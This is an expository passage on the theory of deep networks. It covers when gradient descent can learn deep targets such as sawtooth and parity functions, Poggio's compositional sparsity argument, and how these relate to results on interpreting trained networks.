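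The total of d^(2+ε) examples depends on an unproved conjecture that the leading eigenvectors recover the right features. Tabanelli and colleagues prove supporting bounds only for ε below 1/3. In their experiments at ε = 1/2, with 80 to 140 inputs, the error dropped when the number of examples was near the predicted d^2.5. With 100 inputs and a million examples, exactly ten eigenvalues were separated from the rest.

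### A signal for every layer

In all these successes, a layer can find something useful before the later layers are right. For radial targets, random first-layer neurons give the distance from the origin, and the target depends on that distance in a simple way. In the example of Dandi and colleagues, tanh(h) tends to rise with h, so the labels correlate with h and provide information about it before any layer has learned tanh. Their theorem requires such a correlation. It also requires the polynomial to have a quadratic part, which lets the first layer find its weighted sums. Tabanelli and colleagues need the correlation condition too.

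Dandi and colleagues also describe a target that is an exception to the rule. Its label is the sign of the product of three hidden features, h_1, h_2 and h_3. When the features are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, knowing only one or two of them does not help predict the label. A layer that finds only one feature therefore does not reduce the loss.

The same problem recurs many times with the sawtooth. Suppose the first ten layers of a 20-layer network already compute ten perfect hats. The other ten must apply the ten-hat sawtooth h_10 to the output of the first ten. A smooth function of that output still has almost no correlation with the labels, so the network is hardly better than chance even though half of its layers are already correct.

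Approximating x² with sawtooths uses the same hats, but here every layer improves the result, because each sawtooth divides the maximum error by four. The tenth sawtooth, however, reduces the error by less than a millionth, so getting the later layers right barely lowers the training loss. This fits the experiments of Milkert and colleagues, in which standard training gave poor accuracy.

### Depth and explanations of deep learning

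Some explanations of deep learning's success start from the idea that useful functions consist of many simple steps. *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025), which lists the AI model GPT-5 as a co-author, makes this idea precise. It shows that any function a computer can evaluate efficiently to a given number of digits can be broken down into polynomially many steps, each with at most three inputs.

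The argument uses a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. At each step, every cell of the machine's memory is updated based on only a few neighbouring cells. Writing out all the steps gives a circuit of small gates, and a few neurons can replace each gate. The resulting network is polynomial in size, though it may have to be deep.

Building a function from steps that each take few inputs also avoids the curse of dimensionality. For example, a function of eight inputs might combine them in pairs, then keep combining the results in pairs, using seven functions of two inputs each. If these functions have two bounded derivatives and the permitted error is 0.01, the standard rate gives about 100 neurons for each, or 700 in all. For a general function of eight inputs with the same smoothness, it gives about 100 million. These figures leave out constants and logarithmic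 factors.

Poggio cites the theorems of Telgarsky and of Eldan and Shamir as evidence that such functions need depth. He also argues that the small steps make learning efficient, but the learnability results conflict with a broad reading of his thesis. The parity of a hidden subset of bits breaks down into steps with two inputs each, yet no efficient statistical query algorithm can learn it. A short sequence of simple steps is therefore not enough to make a function learnable from inputs and outputs.

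Poggio's learning theorem avoids this conflict by assuming data that show the result of every intermediate step, so the learner has to learn only one small gate at a time. Parity is easy to learn from such data, and so is the sawtooth, since each step is a hat function that two neurons can compute. The paper doesn't discuss the hardness results of 2019 and 2021, and it has no theorem for data without the intermediate steps.

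The difficulty of learning the alternating labels depends heavily on the form of the input. Gradient descent fails on this target when the network receives the number as a single input. Poggio's networks receive each number as separate binary digits, so the n-th digit is one of the inputs and the network only has to copy it.

Researchers who study the insides of trained networks often suggest that training searches for compact programs built from reusable parts. The best-known example is a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113. It first memorised its training examples and much later switched to a general method based on trigonometry, which Neel Nanda and colleagues reconstructed from its weights in 2023. The training data contained questions and answers but no intermediate steps.

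Depth separations support part of this idea, because they show that a deep network can store some multi-step programs far more compactly than a shallow one, but they don't show that training finds those programs. The sawtooth is a very compact program, just a hat function applied m times, yet gradient descent from standard initial weights doesn't find it. If training does search for programs, it must favour those whose partial versions already reduce the error.

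Malach and Shalev-Shwartz suggest that real data usually allow this kind of partial progress. They note that deeper networks tend to do better on practical tasks, but shallower ones already do well.
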